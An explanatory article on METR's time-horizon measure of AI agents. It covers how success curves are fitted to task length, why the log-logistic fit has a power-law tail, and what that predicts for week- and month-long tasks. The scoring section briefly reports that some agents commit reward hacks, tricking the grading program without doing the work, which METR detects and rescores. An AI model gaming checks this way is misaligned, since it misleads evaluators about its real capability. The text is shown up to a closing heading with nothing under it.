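# Power-law tails in AI time-horizon curves: predicting success on week-long and month-long tasks

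## How success curves are fitted to task length

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length means the time a skilled human needs for the task. An agent is a language model together with software, called a scaffold, that lets the model run commands, edit files and work through many steps on its own. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. Newspapers, forecasters and campaigners now cite METR's chart of horizons against release dates as evidence of how fast AI is improving.

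A time horizon is one point on a success curve, S(t), which gives the share of attempts an agent completes, averaged over tasks of length t hours. METR fits this curve to tasks that take people between a second and about a day, but much of the practical interest is in jobs that take a week or a month. Predictions for those jobs depend on how quickly the curve falls beyond the longest measured tasks. METR's type of curve has a power-law tail, meaning that it falls roughly as a power of task length. If the risk of failure is instead the same in every hour of work, the curve falls exponentially, which is much faster. The two curves can be close over the measured tasks and still give very different predictions for a month-long task.

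### Timing the humans

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first suite, TH1.0, which combines 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps in a programmer's day and take 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, using conversion rules inferred from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster on a graphics processor. TH1.1, the version current before November 2026, has 228 tasks in 79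 families of similar tasks.

To measure how long each task takes, METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete it while being timed. For TH1.0, they made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one engineer succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4).

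Failed attempts are left out of this average, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Some tasks have no usable human times, often because nobody finished them, so an expert's estimate is used instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is the case for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1. Long tasks rely on such estimates more often than short ones.

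An eight-hour task is one that would take a capable newcomer eight hours. The engineers METR hires know the field but have never seen the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repair jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Task length is also not the time the agent takes, which is usually several times less.

Many small jobs do not add up to a long task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, gives the example of 1,000 separate one-hour math problems. METR counts these as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide the work. The long tasks METR has in mind resemble debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A prediction about week-long tasks therefore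 applies to a week of connected work and does not carry over to a week's worth of unrelated tickets.

### Scoring the agents

Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, in the same environment and with the same instructions as the humans. METR grades each attempt as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have a right answer that determines the grade. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets the passing threshold at human level, which for the RE-Bench problems is the average score that people reached after seven to nine hours. Staff also look for reward hacks, attempts in which the agent tricked the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them.

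Testing one agent produces a list of passes and fails, each paired with a task length. Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours it passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and passed the rest some of the time. S(t) is an average over tasks that the agent finds easy, hard and in between, so a 50% success rate at two hours does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of passing every two-hour task.

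### Odds, logits and the fitted line

METR summarises the list with a logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to a number. The method converts the probability of success to a logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the odds are successes divided by failures. If an agent passes 8 attempts out of 10, for example, its probability of success is 0.8, its odds are 8/2, or 4 to 1, and its logit is ln 4, or about 1.39. Logits are used because a straight line drawn through probabilities eventually goes below 0 or above 1. A logit can take any value, so every point on a straight line through logits converts back to a valid probability.

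Logistic regression therefore draws its line through the logits, and METR plots them against the logarithm of task length. With logarithms to base 2, the equation is

logit S(t) = α − b · log2(t),

where α sets the height of the line and b is the amount by which the logit drops each time the task length doubles.

The fit uses the logarithm of task length because the tasks range from about one second to 30 hours. On an ordinary axis, the 66 shortest tasks would all sit in the first 0.03% of the scale, and a handful of day-long tasks would dominate the fit. On a logarithmic axis, the whole range is about 17 doublings, and the step from two minutes to four counts the same as the step from eight hours to sixteen. There is fair support for this choice in the data. When Kwa and colleagues averaged all their agents' success rates on each task and plotted the averages against log length, a straight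 line accounted for roughly 80% of the variation.

The straight line relating difficulty to log task length is still an approximation. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems with a flexible curve instead, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises close to linearly with log length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

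For talking about horizons it helps to rewrite the same line in terms of the 50% horizon, h, and a slope, β, in natural-log units:

logit S(t) = β · (ln h − ln t), or equivalently S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

This is the log-logistic curve. The slopes β and b describe the same steepness, with β = b/ln 2 ≈ 1.44b. The odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β.

For each agent, the fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 near-identical tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

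### Reading off a horizon

At the 50% horizon the odds are even, the logit is zero and t equals h. At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β).

A hypothetical agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has odds of success equal to 4 divided by the task length in hours.

| Task length | Odds of success | Logit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
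| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | −0.69 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | 20% |

The 50% horizon is four hours and the 80% horizon is one hour. This gap is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A steeper curve would bring the two horizons closer together.

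The same algebra gives a horizon for any success rate. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For the invented agent, the formula gives a 5% horizon of 76 hours, nearly two working weeks, and it would give the same figure even if no task in the suite had taken anyone longer than a day.

### Where the measurements run out

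No task in METR's TH1.1 suite is longer than 30 hours, and few come near that, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In February 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR counted 19 tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four of them reliably. Agents this capable fail few of the suite's tasks, which leaves little data for estimating their limits.

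METR estimates its margins of error by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A few tasks had a large effect on the estimate. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over seven, almost entirely because the public set includes RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

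On 8 May 2026, the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR put a notice on its chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The warning concerns the 50% horizon, which is the best-determined point on the curve. Estimating a success rate at 40 or 167 hours also depends on the slope, and on that slope holding well past the final data point.

### The November 2026 update

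METR responded with a new task suite, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Capabilities on checkable work are still growing exponentially, but the results are different for tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been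 clearly below it.

Newsroom America puts the horizon's doubling time on the earlier plot at four months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for models released from 2019 to early 2025, so the shorter figure presumably describes the more recent and faster part of the trend. Doubling times are less sensitive than horizons to errors in measuring task length. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the human timings, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between engineers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

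The doubling time gives a rough idea of how far the frontier has moved since Opus 4.6. A 12-hour horizon grows in nine months to about 30 hours if horizons double every 207 days, and to about 57 hours if they double every four months. These figures are extrapolations, but even the slower rate reaches the longest tasks in TH1.1 by November 2026.

Longer tasks let evaluators check a curve over a wider range, but they do not remove the need to extrapolate. A working week is 40 hours, and a working month, by the convention of Kwa and colleagues, is 167. For Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon, the week is a little over three horizons long and the month about fourteen. Cotra thought agents had already done better on some very long, well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, than a naive reading of their horizons would suggest. Whether that is surprising depends on the success rate one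 expected, and two reasonable curves with the same horizon can imply very different rates for a 40-hour or 167-hour task.

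## Why a logistic fit in log time gives a power law

The log-logistic curve declines slowly at long task lengths because it approximates a power law when successes are rare. METR's fit is a straight line between the logit of the success rate and the logarithm of task length. The logit is the logarithm of successes divided by failures. If an agent fails almost every time, the number of failures nearly equals the number of attempts, so the logit is almost the same as the logarithm of the success rate. At a 1% success rate, for example, the logit is −4.595 and the logarithm of the success rate is −4.605. At low success rates, the fit is therefore also nearly a straight line between the logarithms of success rate and task length, which means that the success rate approximately follows a power law in task length.

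### From the fitted line to the tail

The fitted line, logit S(t) = β(ln h − ln t), sets the odds of success:

S/(1 − S) = (h/t)^β.

Solving for S gives the log-logistic curve:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

On a task much longer than the horizon, (t/h)^β is far larger than 1. The 1 in the denominator stops mattering, which leaves

S(t) ≈ (h/t)^β.

The slope β is the exponent of the tail, while the horizon h only sets its height. Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's fit, usually called "logistic", looks logistic only on a logarithmic axis. As a function of task length itself, it is log-logistic, which has a much heavier tail.

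The power law always overstates the true success rate S, by a factor of 1/(1 − S). When S is 1%, the power law is too high by about a hundredth of S, and when S is 10%, by about a ninth of S. At the horizon, where S is 50%, the power law gives 100%.

With β = 1, the formula simplifies to S = h/(h + t). Jacob Hilton's blog post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* derives this case from a contest between the agent and the task. In the comments, Ord compares the contest to a raffle. An agent with a four-hour horizon gets four tickets and a 12-hour task gets 12, so the agent wins a quarter of the draws. Once the task has most of the tickets, doubling its length roughly halves the agent's chance of winning.

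The curve is also symmetric around the horizon, so the success rate on tasks ten times longer than the horizon equals the failure rate on tasks ten times shorter. An agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1 succeeds on 20% of 16-hour tasks and fails on 20% of one-hour tasks. Because a single β describes both ends, failures on short tasks affect the fit's predictions for long ones.

### Finding β in published figures

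METR's code reports the base-2 slope as a negative coefficient, because success falls as tasks get longer. The conversion to β is therefore

β = −coefficient/ln 2.

Hilton ran METR's code and published the raw output for the agents of early 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a coefficient of −0.70 and an intercept of 4.13, so its β is 0.70/0.693, or 1.01. Its horizon is the task length at which the logit reaches zero, so log2(t) = 4.13/0.70 = 5.9 and t is about 60 minutes, close to the 59 minutes METR reported. OpenAI's o1 had a coefficient of −0.51, so its β is 0.74.

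Forgetting to convert the raw coefficient causes a large error far from the horizon. At 100 times the horizon, β = 1.01 gives a success rate of 0.9%, while mistaking the raw 0.70 for β gives 3.8%. Raising e to the raw coefficient, taken with a negative sign, gives the factor by which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success. This factor is 0.50 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.60 for o1.

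Published results often include horizons but no coefficients. Two horizons from the same fit are enough to recover the slope. METR gives the horizon for any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). Setting p to 0.8, writing t80 for the 80% horizon and solving for β gives

β = ln 4 / ln(h/t80).

Ord quotes horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The formula gives β = ln 4 / ln(59/15) = 1.01, which matches the β converted from Hilton's coefficient. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between 1.0 and 0.77.

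Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, notes that β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. This ratio is worth checking first because several properties of the curve change at β = 1. For any two different success rates p and q, with horizons t_p and t_q, β is (logit p − logit q)/ln(t_q/t_p).

### Where the power law begins

On a graph with logarithmic axes for both success and length, a pure power law is a straight line. The log-logistic curve bends gradually towards one. Its slope at any point is

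d ln S / d ln t = −β(1 − S).

To derive this, we can set u = (t/h)^β, so that ln S = −ln(1 + u). Each 1% increase in t raises u by about β%, so the slope of ln S against ln t is −βu/(1 + u). Since u/(1 + u) is the failure rate, 1 − S, the slope equals −β(1 − S).

The local exponent is therefore β multiplied by the failure rate. It is 0.2β where the agent succeeds 80% of the time, 0.5β at the horizon, and 0.9β where success has dropped to 10%. The curve is roughly a power law from about that last point on, which is at 9 times the horizon if the slope β is 1 and 23 times the horizon if β is 0.7.

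Few of METR's measurements of strong agents come from that region. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, so the 30-hour limit of TH1.1 is only 2.5 times its horizon. With β = 1, the predicted success rate at 30 hours is 29% and the local exponent is about 0.7. Weaker agents have many tasks far beyond their horizons. Hilton's coefficients imply a horizon of about five minutes for the original GPT-4, so an eight-hour task is about 90 times its horizon. But the fitted success rate at that length is under 3%, so the results there are mostly failures.

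The bend also makes it risky to estimate an exponent directly from success rates near the horizon. Suppose an agent with β = 1 succeeds on half the tasks of length h and a third of those of length 2h. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.58. Extrapolating it to 16h gives a 9.9% success rate, while the log-logistic curve that produced both points gives 5.9%.

On an ordinary percentage scale, the curve is steepest at the horizon. Hilton calculates that success drops there by about 17β percentage points per doubling of task length. Beyond the horizon, each doubling reduces success by fewer percentage points than the one before, although the proportional loss keeps growing towards its limit.

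### A constant rate of failure

The usual alternative begins with a picture of how tasks go wrong. Suppose a task consists of n steps that each take a person the same amount of time. The agent must get every step right, and it fails each one with probability ε, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is then

S = (1 − ε)^n.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which credits the argument to Sinha and colleagues, solves this for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level q, giving n = ln q / ln(1 − ε). When errors are rare, this is approximately −ln q / ε, so halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon.

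The number of steps is proportional to task length, so ln S falls in a straight line as t increases. Choosing the units so that success is one half at t = h gives the constant-hazard curve:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a four-hour horizon and six-minute steps has to complete 40 steps in a row to finish a four-hour task. To succeed half the time, it must get each step right with probability 2^(−1/40), about 98.3%. An eight-hour task has 80 steps, so the agent succeeds 25% of the time.

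The choice of six minutes is arbitrary because, as Ord notes, under a constant hazard the chance of success is the same whether an hour's work is treated as a single task or cut into pieces of any size, equal or unequal. Ord also uses the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's part, it finishes both only 25% of the time. In this model the horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope, and the chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on how much of the task is already complete.

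This curve has no slope to estimate, so the 50% horizon h determines every other point on it. The horizon for success rate p is h · ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For a log-logistic curve with β = 1, the fractions are a quarter, a ninth and a ninety-ninth.

The 80% horizons of the two curves are close enough that one curve can be mistaken for the other. Putting the constant-hazard ratio of 0.322 into the two-horizon formula gives β = 1.22, even though the constant-hazard curve has no power-law tail. A slope calculated this way describes the curve only if the curve is log-logistic. The word "exponential" can also mislead. Kwa and colleagues describe the fall in average success as "well-fit by an exponential model", but they mean that the success rate falls linearly with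 the logarithm of task length, not that it decays exponentially.

### What happens when the length doubles

Under a constant hazard, doubling the length squares the success rate:

S(2t) = 2^(−2t/h) = S(t)².

Squaring a success rate near 100% barely lowers it, so 99% becomes about 98%. Squaring a low success rate reduces it by a much larger factor, from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.01%.

On a log-logistic curve, doubling the length multiplies the odds by 2^(−β), whatever the length. When success is rare the odds and the success rate are almost equal, so

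S(2t) ≈ 2^(−β) · S(t).

When β = 1, doubling the task length changes the success rate from S to exactly S/(2 − S). A 10% success rate becomes 5.3%, and each later doubling very nearly halves the rate.

| Task length | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| h | 50% | 50% |
| 2h | 33% | 25% |
| 4h | 20% | 6.3% |
| 8h | 11% | 0.39% |
| 16h | 5.9% | 0.0015% |

At twice the horizon, the log-logistic and constant-hazard success rates differ by eight percentage points, a gap that a few unusually easy or hard tasks could hide. At 16 times the horizon, the log-logistic rate is almost 4,000 times the constant-hazard rate.

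### The hazard of each curve

Survival analysis, the statistics of how long people live or machines last, describes such curves by their hazards. Germán Rodríguez's Princeton lecture slides, *Survival Analysis* (2018), define the hazard as −d ln S/dt, the rate of failure among those that have not yet failed. For AI agents, task length takes the place of time. The constant-hazard curve has a hazard of ln 2/h at every task length, or about 17% per hour for a four-hour horizon.

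For the log-logistic curve, the hazard follows from the slope on logarithmic axes. Dividing that slope by t and changing its sign gives

hazard = (β/t) · (1 − S(t)) = (β/t) · (t/h)^β / (1 + (t/h)^β).

At long lengths S approaches zero and the hazard approaches β/t, which doesn't depend on the horizon. With β = 1, the hazard is about 1% per hour at 100 hours and 0.5% per hour at 200 hours, provided that both lengths are far beyond the horizon. Two agents with the same β but different horizons therefore have almost the same hazard far out in the tail, though the one with the longer horizon has a higher success rate at those lengths.

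A hazard of β/t, where β is constant, always produces a power law. Adding up this hazard between two task lengths gives β times the logarithm of their ratio, so each doubling of task length reduces the success rate by the same proportion, whatever the starting length. Under a constant hazard, each doubling reduces the success rate by a larger proportion than the one before, because it adds twice as many hours at the same risk per hour.

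Zhao shows that the log-logistic hazard falls throughout when β is at most 1, and rises before it falls when β is greater than 1. In the second case, the hazard peaks at h(β − 1)^(1/β). Zhao estimates that β is 1.11 for GPT-5 on TH1.0, which puts the peak at about a seventh of the horizon, so the hazard still falls over most of the range.

With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the hazard is 1/(4 + t) per hour. It falls from 25% per hour at the start to 12.5% at the horizon and 5% at 16 hours. The constant hazard of 17% per hour is lower than the falling hazard for the first hour and three quarters and higher afterward, which allows the two success curves to meet at 50%. These hazards are averages over many tasks. As Zhao points out, horizon data never include the same task at two lengths, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if no agent becomes more reliable as it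 works.

The Weibull curve lets the hazard change without going as far as 1/t:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

The Weibull hazard is (κ ln 2/h) · (t/h)^(κ − 1). It is constant when κ = 1, rises when κ is above 1, and falls when κ is below 1. Even when it falls, it does so more slowly than 1/t, so the success rate eventually drops faster than any power law. The local exponent on logarithmic axes is κ ln 2 · (t/h)^κ, which keeps growing with t, whereas the log-logistic exponent levels off at β.

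A Weibull curve can still stay close to a log-logistic one up to about eight horizons. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord reports values of κ around 0.6 for AI agents. With κ = 0.6, the Weibull success rate is 35% at two horizons, 20% at four and 9% at eight. The log-logistic curve with β = 1 gives 33%, 20% and 11%. But by 32 horizons, the Weibull rate is 0.4% and the log-logistic rate is 3%.

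Ord notes that for a fixed 50% horizon, a lower κ means more success on very long tasks and less on very short ones. Far below the horizon, the Weibull failure probability is roughly ln 2 · (t/h)^κ, so with a smaller κ it falls more slowly as tasks get shorter. The log-logistic failure probability is roughly (t/h)^β in the same range, but the fitted values of κ and β can differ. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull fit as on the log-logistic fit.

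### When the mean is infinite

If an agent works through an endless task until it fails at length T, the success curve gives the probability that T exceeds t. The 50% horizon is the median of T, and the area under the curve is the mean of T.

Under a constant hazard that area is h/ln 2, or 1.44 horizons. For a log-logistic curve it may be infinite. With β = 1, the area up to some length M is

h · ln(1 + M/h),

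which has no upper limit. For a four-hour horizon it is 9.6 hours when M is 40 hours, 18.5 hours when M is 400, and 27.6 hours when M is 4,000. Every further tenfold extension adds about nine hours. The curve keeps falling, but the stretch of lengths covered grows quickly enough to compensate. With β below 1 the tail is heavier and the area grows faster still.

When β is above 1, the mean is finite and equals h · (π/β)/sin(π/β), which is 5.2 horizons at β = 1.2, 10 at β = 1.1 and about 100 at β = 1.01. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose β is 1.01, would have a median of one hour and a mean of about 100 hours, and a slightly lower β would make the mean infinite. In Zhao's estimates, the mean is infinite for 17 of 32 models on TH1.0 and 19 of 20 on TH1.1.

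The infinite mean is a property of the fitted formula, and almost all the area under the curve comes from task lengths at which nobody has tested the agent, so it does not imply that any agent can work indefinitely. It does rule out treating the horizon as an average. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes the horizon as the expected length of task that a model will complete, but in statistics "expected" refers to the mean, which is infinite for most of these fits. The median is always well defined, and the few longest tasks influence it much less.

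### How the link function sets the tail

The power law comes from combining a logistic curve with the logarithm of task length. A logistic curve has an exponential tail in whatever variable is on its horizontal axis. If that variable is x = ln(t/h), the tail is e^(−βx), which equals (t/h)^(−β). If the variable were task length itself, the tail would be exponential in task length.

Kwa and colleagues took the logistic form from item response theory, which is used in scoring exams to relate a candidate's chance of answering a question correctly to the question's difficulty. Other link functions would also turn a straight line into probabilities between 0 and 1. Rodríguez writes the general case as a regression for the logarithm of T with a random term. The tutorial *Smooth Transformation Models for Survival Analysis* (Siegfried, Tamási and Hothorn, 2024) explains that an extreme-value distribution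 for this term produces the Weibull curve, a logistic distribution produces the log-logistic curve, and a normal distribution produces the log-normal curve. The tail of this term's distribution determines how success declines on long tasks.

The table gives five possibilities. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a and c are positive slopes.

| Link and horizontal axis | Straight line | Success curve S(t) | Decline at long lengths |
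|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, ln t | ln(S/(1 − S)) = β ln(h/t) | 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) | (h/t)^β, a power law |
| Complementary log-log, ln t | ln(−ln S) = κ ln(t/h) + ln(ln 2) | 2^(−(t/h)^κ) | Weibull; exponential if κ = 1 |
| Normal (probit), ln t | Φ⁻¹(S) = a ln(h/t) | Φ(a ln(h/t)) | Roughly exp(−a²(ln(t/h))²/2), faster than any power but slower than exponential |
| Cauchy, ln t | tan(π(S − ½)) = a ln(h/t) | ½ + arctan(a ln(h/t))/π | 1/(πa ln(t/h)), only as 1/log t |
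| Logit, t | ln(S/(1 − S)) = c(h − t) | 1/(1 + e^(c(t − h))) | e^(−c(t − h)), exponential |

The complementary log-log link, applied here to the failure rate, is the natural choice for modeling hazards. The total hazard accumulated up to length t is −ln S, and the link makes its logarithm a straight line in log t. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) notes that a standard family of continuous-time hazard models corresponds exactly to a yes-or-no regression with this link. An evaluator could run that regression on the same passes and fails to get a Weibull curve. Fixing the shape parameter κ at 1 would give the constant-hazard curve.

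To see how much the link matters, suppose that every curve passes through 80% success at a quarter of the horizon and 50% at the horizon, as a log-logistic curve with β = 1 does. The formulas then give the following success rates on longer tasks.

| Link and horizontal axis | 4h | 16h | 64h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, ln t | 20% | 11% | 7.6% |
| Logit, ln t | 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| Normal, ln t | 20% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
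| Complementary log-log, ln t | 12% | 0.12% | 1 in a billion |
| Logit, t | 0.4% | 1 in a trillion | effectively zero |

The Cauchy, logit and normal links agree exactly at 4h because all three are symmetric around the horizon. The logit and normal links are still only 1.3 percentage points apart at 16h, which is why statisticians often treat them as interchangeable. But in the far tail, each doubling of task length reduces the log-logistic success rate by the same fraction, while the log-normal success rate falls by a fraction that grows with each doubling.

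A logistic curve in plain task length has two other problems. It squeezes the short tasks together, and with these two points it gives a success rate of only 86% on tasks of zero length. Using the logarithm of task length solves both problems, but it also produces the heavy tail.

METR tried Cauchy and Weibull curves in its 2026 review of modelling choices. The Cauchy curve's heavy tails allow for agents' occasional failures on short tasks, which would be very rare under a logistic fit. The curve is symmetric, so its tail is equally heavy at the long end, where predicted success barely declines as task length rises from 16 to 64 times the horizon. Another of METR's variants multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that even the easiest task carries a small risk of failure. The tail remains a power law with the same exponent, because a constant factor only rescales it.

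Neither adjustment was a response to evidence about very long tasks. METR notes that because TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, the right-hand tail of the curve "is not meaningfully constrained".

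## Calculating success at a week and a month

A few lines of arithmetic turn a published fit into a prediction for a longer task. The predicted success rate depends on the horizon, the slope and the family of curve, and a headline figure gives only the horizon. The success rates in this section are calculated from published horizons, not measured.

### The procedure

1. Express the task's length t in working hours. A week is 40 and a month is 167. On the same basis a quarter is about 500 hours and a year about 2,000. Counting calendar hours instead would give a 30-day month 720 hours, more than four times too many.
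2. Find h and β. If the source gives no coefficient, the 50% horizon h and the 80% horizon t80 give β = ln 4 / ln(h/t80).
3. Choose where the curves should agree. The usual choice is the 50% horizon.
4. Divide t by h to get the length in horizons, r. Success is then 1/(1 + r^β) on the log-logistic curve, 2^(−r) under a constant hazard and 2^(−r^κ) on a Weibull curve.
5. Compare the results at more than one length, because the ratio between them changes quickly.

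A Weibull curve has two parameters, so it can pass through both the 50% and 80% horizons. At the 80% horizon, r^κ = ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 on the Weibull curve, and r^β = 0.25 on the log-logistic curve. Taking logarithms of both equations and dividing gives κ ≈ 0.82β.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as of March 2026

Opus 4.6 is no longer a frontier model, but METR published enough about its fit to allow a full calculation. The 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon has to be worked out from METR's review of modelling choices, which lists 1 hour 16 minutes after a correction for errors in the human timings and puts the effect of that correction at +9%. The uncorrected figure is therefore about 1 hour 10 minutes. With h = 12 hours, the slope is

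β = ln 4 / ln(12/1.17) = 0.59,

or 0.6 in round numbers. This is a shallow slope, and failures on very easy tasks may have made it shallower than it should be.

A month is 167 hours, or 13.9 times the 12-hour horizon. The log-logistic curve gives a success rate of 1/(1 + 13.9^0.6) = 1/5.85, or 17%. A constant hazard gives 2^(−13.9), or about 1 in 15,000. The Weibull curve through the same two horizons has κ = 0.49.

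| Curve | Week (3.3 horizons) | Month (13.9 horizons) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 33% | 17% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.49 | 29% | 8% |
| Constant hazard | 10% | 0.0065% |

At a week, the log-logistic prediction is about three times the constant-hazard one, and someone deciding whether to give the model a week-long job would probably supervise it closely in either case. At a month, the ratio is about 2,600, and the decision depends on which prediction is right. An agent that completes one month-long project in six, as the log-logistic curve predicts, is worth trying if failures do little harm and are easy to spot. At the constant-hazard rate of one in 15,000, the agent would be useless for month-long projects.

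The Weibull curve has no power-law tail, but it predicts a success rate close to the log-logistic curve's on week-long tasks and half as high on month-long tasks. A success rate of several percent for Opus 4.6 on month-long tasks would therefore be weak evidence for a power law.

The curves differ more clearly in how long a task must be before success falls to a given level. Under a constant hazard, Opus 4.6's success rate falls to 10% at 40 hours and 1% at 80 hours. The Weibull curve reaches those levels at about 140 and 590 hours. The log-logistic curve reaches 10% at 467 hours, or nearly three months of full-time work, and 1% at about 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years. That last number is hard to take seriously as a forecast, but it comes from the same two parameters as the 17%, with the curve extrapolated further.

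Multiplying the success rates for four separate weeks gives the success rate for a month only under a constant hazard. The log-logistic curve gives 33% at a week and 17% at a month (160 hours), but multiplying four weeks at 33% gives about 1%.

The 17% success rate is an average over tasks, so it doesn't mean that about six attempts at a given task will produce one success. Repeated attempts don't help on tasks that the agent always fails.

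### How much comes from the slope and how much from the tail

The log-logistic and constant-hazard curves for Opus 4.6 belong to different families and also fall at different rates at the 12-hour horizon, where they cross. A fair test of the tail alone would compare two curves with the same value and slope at that point.

On logarithmic axes, the local exponent at the horizon is ln 2 (0.69) for the constant-hazard curve and β/2 for the log-logistic curve, so the two match when β = 2 ln 2 (1.39). With this β, the log-logistic curve gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of 2.5% at a month, about 390 times the constant-hazard prediction. Because the slopes at the horizon match, this difference comes only from the choice of curve family. Reducing β from 1.39 to the fitted 0.6 raises the prediction to 17%, a further factor of nearly 7.

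This calculation attributes most of the increase over the constant-hazard prediction to the tail, but that result depends on changing the tail before the slope. We can instead change the slope first, within the Weibull family. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.43 has a local exponent of 0.30 at the horizon, the same as the log-logistic curve with β = 0.6. It predicts 11% success at a month, about 1,800 times the constant-hazard figure. Switching from this curve to the log-logistic one then raises the prediction by only a factor of 1.5.

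| Success at a month, h = 12 hours | Steep at the horizon (exponent 0.69) | Shallow at the horizon (exponent 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull family | 0.0065% | 11% |
| Log-logistic family | 2.5% | 17% |

The steep Weibull curve in the table is the constant-hazard curve. The tail makes a huge difference when the curve is steep and very little when it is shallow, so no single number can express its share of the gap. METR's data show a shallow curve, so the shallow column gives the more useful comparison for Opus 4.6 at a month. There, an evaluator who is sure of the slope can choose the wrong family of curves and still estimate the success rate to within a factor of two.

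The choice of curve family matters more for longer tasks. For a year-long task, which is 167 times Opus 4.6's horizon, the shallow Weibull curve gives 0.18% and the log-logistic one 4.4%, a factor of 25. At a week, the slope matters more than the family. Changing the family at the steep slope raises success from 10% to 16%, and reducing the slope then doubles it to 33%.

### A model with a 40-hour horizon

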